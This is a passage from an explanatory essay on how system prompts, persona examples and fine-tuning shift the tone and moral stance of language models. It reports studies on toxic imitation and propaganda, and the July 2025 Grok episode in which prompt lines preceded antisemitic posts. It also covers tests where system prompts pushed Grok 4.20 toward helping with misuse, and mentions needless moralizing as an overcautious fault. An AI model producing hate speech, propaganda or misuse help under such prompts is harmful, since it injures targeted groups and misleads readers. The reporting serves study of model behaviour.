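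*Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Abdulhai, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2023) provides early evidence that prompts can shift a model's moral emphasis. The researchers gave GPT-3 a 30-question survey that scores how much weight a person puts on each of the five moral foundations. The scores stayed fairly stable when they put unrelated dialogue from books before the questions, but changed when they used prompts chosen to emphasise one moral concern.

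The change carried over to a task about giving money to a children's charity. GPT-3 offered 39 per cent less with a prompt that emphasised preventing harm than with one that emphasised loyalty. The direction is surprising and may be partly due to chance, since the researchers ran each prompt only 20 times and the possible donations ranged from $10 to $250. Still, the result suggests that a prompt about values can have effects its author would not predict.

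GPT-4.1 changed many of its verdicts when van Nuenen and Sachdeva moved its instructions, unchanged, into the system prompt, so a prompt meant to change only the tone might also change the verdict.

### Imitating real users

A prompt can also contain examples of the style it asks for. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues, 2025) used such prompts to make models imitate 1,186 real people who had discussed the 2024 US presidential election on X. The study covered a smaller and a larger model from each of Google, Mistral and DeepSeek.

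Each model replied to a tweet that a real person had also answered. One prompt gave only a score for the person's political leaning. The other gave the person's user name, profile text and 30 of their tweets. The researchers scored the replies with Google's Perspective tool and counted those above 0.6 as toxic.

About 5 per cent of the real people's replies were toxic. When given only a political leaning, every model produced few toxic replies. Toxicity rose when the models were given the 30 tweets, and Google's models exceeded the human rate.

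Nudo and colleagues also compared each reply with the tweets in its prompt:

percentile of a reply = share of the 30 tweets that are no more toxic than the reply

If a model matched its user's usual toxicity, about half of its replies would score above the 50th percentile of the 30 tweets it had been shown, and only about one in 31 would be at least as toxic as all of them. Nearly all the models tended to score above the 50th percentile. Google's models also had a sharp peak at the 100th percentile, so an unusual number of their replies were at least as toxic as the user's most toxic tweet.

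A mild reply can count as harsh for a particular user, because if that person's 30 tweets are all polite, even a slightly irritable reply would exceed their range. The comparison also sets replies to political tweets against the person's earlier tweets, which may have been written in calmer moments. The 5 per cent figure avoids both problems because it comes from people's replies to the same tweets, and Google's models exceeded it most clearly.

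The models also exaggerated political identity. When DeepSeek imitated people whose tweets favoured neither party, 71 per cent of its replies were neutral with the short prompt, but only 13 per cent were when the prompt included the tweets. About half of Mistral's replies contained a hashtag, compared with fewer than 4 per cent of people's tweets. This exaggeration may explain why toxicity became more useful for detecting models on X after Pagan and colleagues added a user's own replies to the prompt.

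Nudo and colleagues attribute the exaggeration to how developers train models rather than to prompt design. Their experiment can't establish this, because they varied the prompt but not the training. When the prompt included examples, the same models went from rarely writing toxic political tweets to sometimes writing more toxic ones than people do.

### Asking for propaganda

In *When Agents Persuade*, Jose, Roongta and Greenstadt (2026) took the main claims of 1,000 news articles and told three models to write a persuasive, propaganda-style article about each. A classifier labelled 99 per cent of the articles by GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 as propaganda, and 77 per cent of those by Llama 3.1. When the researchers asked for ordinary articles instead, the figures were 0 per cent for GPT-4o, 24.5 per cent for Mistral and 14.4 per cent for Llama.

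A second set of classifiers was used to detect particular propaganda techniques. All three models used more loaded language, exaggeration and appeals to group pride than human propagandists did. GPT-4o also appealed to fear about four times as often as people did. But Llama and Mistral used less name-calling than people, and GPT-4o used about as much. The models' propaganda was therefore more emotional than people's but didn't contain more personal attacks. This difference matters for outrage because outrage involves blame.

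These counts are rough because the classifiers judge one sentence at a time. For example, the loaded-language classifier flagged a report that sugar prices were "languishing", and the group-pride classifier flagged a post about praying for "our state" after an earthquake.

The researchers then tried to prevent the propaganda, first with a system prompt that called the model a factual assistant and told it not to produce propagandistic material. The prompt had essentially no effect. When the user asked for propaganda anyway, the classifier still labelled 99 per cent of GPT-4o's articles as propaganda.

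Fine-tuning worked much better. The team gave Llama 3.1 pairs of articles about the same claims, one written as propaganda and the other not. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned only from the non-propaganda articles. Direct preference optimization also used the propaganda, as examples to avoid. A third method, odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO), combines the two in a single round of training by teaching the model to predict the non-propaganda article and penalising it for giving high odds to the propaganda. The team then asked the fine-tuned models to write propaganda about 250 new claims.

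| Llama 3.1 | Articles labelled propaganda | Techniques per article |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 77% | 24.1 |
| Direct preference optimization | 28% | 5.3 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14% | 5.7 |
| ORPO | 10% | 1.8 |

The rates of 14 and 10 per cent are about as low as we could expect, since the classifier had flagged 14.4 per cent of the articles that the original Llama wrote when not asked for propaganda. Two people also read 50 of the ORPO model's articles, and each classed at most one as propaganda.

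The reported result for the prompt comes from GPT-4o and the fine-tuning results come from Llama, so they can't be compared directly. The test of the prompt was also unusually hard, because the user asked for exactly what it prohibited. An instruction to stay calm might work well for a man asking about his brother and an empty tank, since he isn't asking for anything it prohibits. Even without a special system prompt, other models, including o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refused to write the propaganda, so their earlier training evidently achieved what the instruction to GPT-4o could not. Training can also work against a prompt. In *Moloch's Bargain*, some harmful behaviour increased after training even though the models had instructions to stay truthful.

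### Grok in July 2025

The best-known case of a prompt changing a chatbot's tone involves Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpacexAI), which replies publicly when users tag its account in posts on X. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published prompt around the July 4 weekend. The new version instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Fortune adds that the prompt required such claims to be substantiated.

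On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Adolf Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI stopped its replies that evening and later published an explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. According to the company, an update late on July 7 had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours. xAI ran experiments on the wording to find which lines were responsible, and blamed three:

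- an instruction to be blunt and not to worry about offending people who are politically correct
- an instruction to understand a post's tone, context and language and reflect them in the reply
- "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging", with a request not to repeat what the post had already said

xAI said these lines had made Grok put an engaging reply ahead of its core values and reinforce hate speech already present in a thread. If so, a few lines gave Grok an incentive much like the one that likes give people. It didn't have to learn from anyone's approval, because the prompt asked for engagement directly.

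xAI removed the old instructions and published a new prompt. Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reports that the company also said it had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". That sounds like a filter on finished replies, which would change what readers see without changing the model or its prompt.

Outsiders cannot fully check xAI's account. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, notes that the line about offending people is missing from the history of Grok's published prompts. Some news coverage instead linked the posts to the published permission to be politically incorrect. The timing fits xAI's explanation somewhat better, since that permission was in place before the old instructions returned. But both were in use on July 8 and may have caused the posts together.

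### Why the episode cannot isolate X posts in training

If xAI's account is right, Grok's instructions changed on the night of July 7 but its training did not, so the instructions better explain the sudden change in tone. Grok trained partly on X posts, and the outrage in them may also have played a part. Czopek cites experts who thought that both the training material and the instructions probably contributed.

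Training may still have affected what Grok wrote under those instructions. In the two-style example, the model learns the columnist's style in training, and the prompt sets how often it uses that style. Grok could have learned extremist rhetoric from X, other websites or news reports that quoted it.

Grok could have learned the rhetoric in its worst posts from training on X, or it could have copied it from the conversation in front of it, because one instruction told it to reflect the tone of the post. A model that had never trained on X could do the same. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to test matched models, trained with and without X posts, on the same threads under both the old and the new instructions. They would also need to count ordinary replies, because news reports collected Grok's worst posts, which do not show what share of its replies was affected.

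The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes a more systematic test, in which *New York Times* reporters ran Grok with system prompts from different dates and asked it 41 political questions. With the May prompt, Grok declined to say whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, citing a lack of neutral statistics. With the July 6 prompt, it answered that the left had been associated with more violent incidents.

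*Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (FlowingData, 2025) quotes a passage reporting that by July 11, more than half of Grok's answers had moved to the right, while about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion. The prompts had a strong effect, but they did not move every answer in the direction xAI's owner seems to have wanted.

A version of Grok sold to businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini. If training on X posts had given Grok a strong political slant, we would expect the business version to show it too. But the test measured only opinions, so Grok could still have picked up a combative tone from X.

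### Later changes to Grok's prompt

xAI did not drop the disputed permission for long. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the prompt for the new Grok 4 allowed well-supported politically incorrect statements, although the company had just removed similar wording from Grok 3's prompt.

When users asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the internet and found a viral meme about "MechaHitler". When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes looked up what Musk or xAI had said. Willison (2025) reports that xAI responded by adding a line to the system prompt requiring answers to come from Grok's "independent analysis". The surname case shows that social media can affect a model's answers through search, regardless of its training data.

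An unofficial copy of a Grok 4 prompt, which pre63 posted on GitHub and last edited in December 2025, still contains the permission. It also includes instructions to treat users as adults and not to "moralize or lecture" if they ask something edgy. The permission is compatible with these instructions, since a model can make a provocative claim without scolding the person who asked.

Prompts may matter more as models get better at following them. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports automated tests in which a tester tried to get a model that could carry out tasks to help with misuse. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 18 per cent of cases, and in 32 per cent when the system prompt encouraged misuse. The older Grok 4 cooperated in 16 per cent with or without such a prompt. xAI calls the increase a side effect of better instruction following.

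These tests concern harmful tasks rather than tone, but a model that follows its system prompt more closely should also respond more strongly to instructions like "be blunt" or "stay calm". Training can still limit what a system prompt changes. In a separate test of harmful requests in ordinary chat, Grok 4.20 refused almost all of them, even when the testers used the system prompt to try to get around its rules.

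### Written rules about moralizing

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character and behaviour the company wants from its models. It lists needless caveats and unrequested lecturing or moralizing as faults of an overcautious assistant. Under the constitution, Claude should by default give balanced information on contested political and moral questions, use neutral rather than loaded words and generally not volunteer its own opinions. It should also avoid false balance where the evidence is clear.

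OpenAI's Model Spec serves a similar purpose for its models. The first version, from 2024, said refusals should never be preachy. Under versions from 2025, the model should describe the main views on a disputed question fairly and point out uncertainty where appropriate, but state clearly that violations of fundamental human rights are wrong.

Both documents treat tone and certainty separately. They discourage unrequested sermons in general, but they call for firm answers to some questions and balanced answers to others. By this standard, telling the man that his brother was wrong isn't moralizing, because he asked. Adding a paragraph about gratitude would be moralizing if he had only asked where to buy petrol at five in the morning.

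These rules state what the companies want, but models may not follow them. The Grok 4.20 card, for example, reports tests of dishonesty, flattery and overconfidence on factual questions, but none of moralizing. There seems to be no published test of whether "do not moralize" works on everyday questions. The closest 2026 test of an instruction against a kind of moral rhetoric is Jose and colleagues' ban on propaganda, which failed.

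In a simple test, researchers could ask one model several hundred ordinary questions with and without the instruction "do not lecture", then have people who don't know which answers are which mark unrequested moral comments, anger and hedges. They would need to count hedges separately because the instruction might also lead the model to leave out the other side of a moral question. The answers would then contain less preaching but sound more certain.

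### Calm wording and fixed judgements

Even an instruction that works could make a model's judgements harder to notice. The columnist's answer about the empty tank is obviously an opinion, so the man may discount it. The calm answer makes the same judgement with the same certainty but sounds more like a statement of fact.

An answer can also be judgmental without using any moral words. "Your brother returned the car without refuelling it, although he knew you had an early start" doesn't call anyone selfish, but it makes the brother look worse by adding that he knew, which the man never said. A count of moral words would miss this, and an outrage classifier probably would too.

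This is a good reason not to treat a calm tone as evidence of fairness. It is a weaker reason to leave the anger in, because an angry answer can slant the facts just as much and may also make a family quarrel worse. A company that wants fairer answers has to ask for more than calm. It could tell the model to separate what the user said from what the model has assumed, and to name a fact that would change the verdict. The man might then read: "He was wrong if he knew you needed the car at five. Did you tell him?"

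Researchers could test such a prompt by changing the facts of the case. If they add that the brother left money for petrol on the kitchen table, a fair answer should become milder. If the model still reaches the same verdict in the same calm words, the prompt has changed only the tone.
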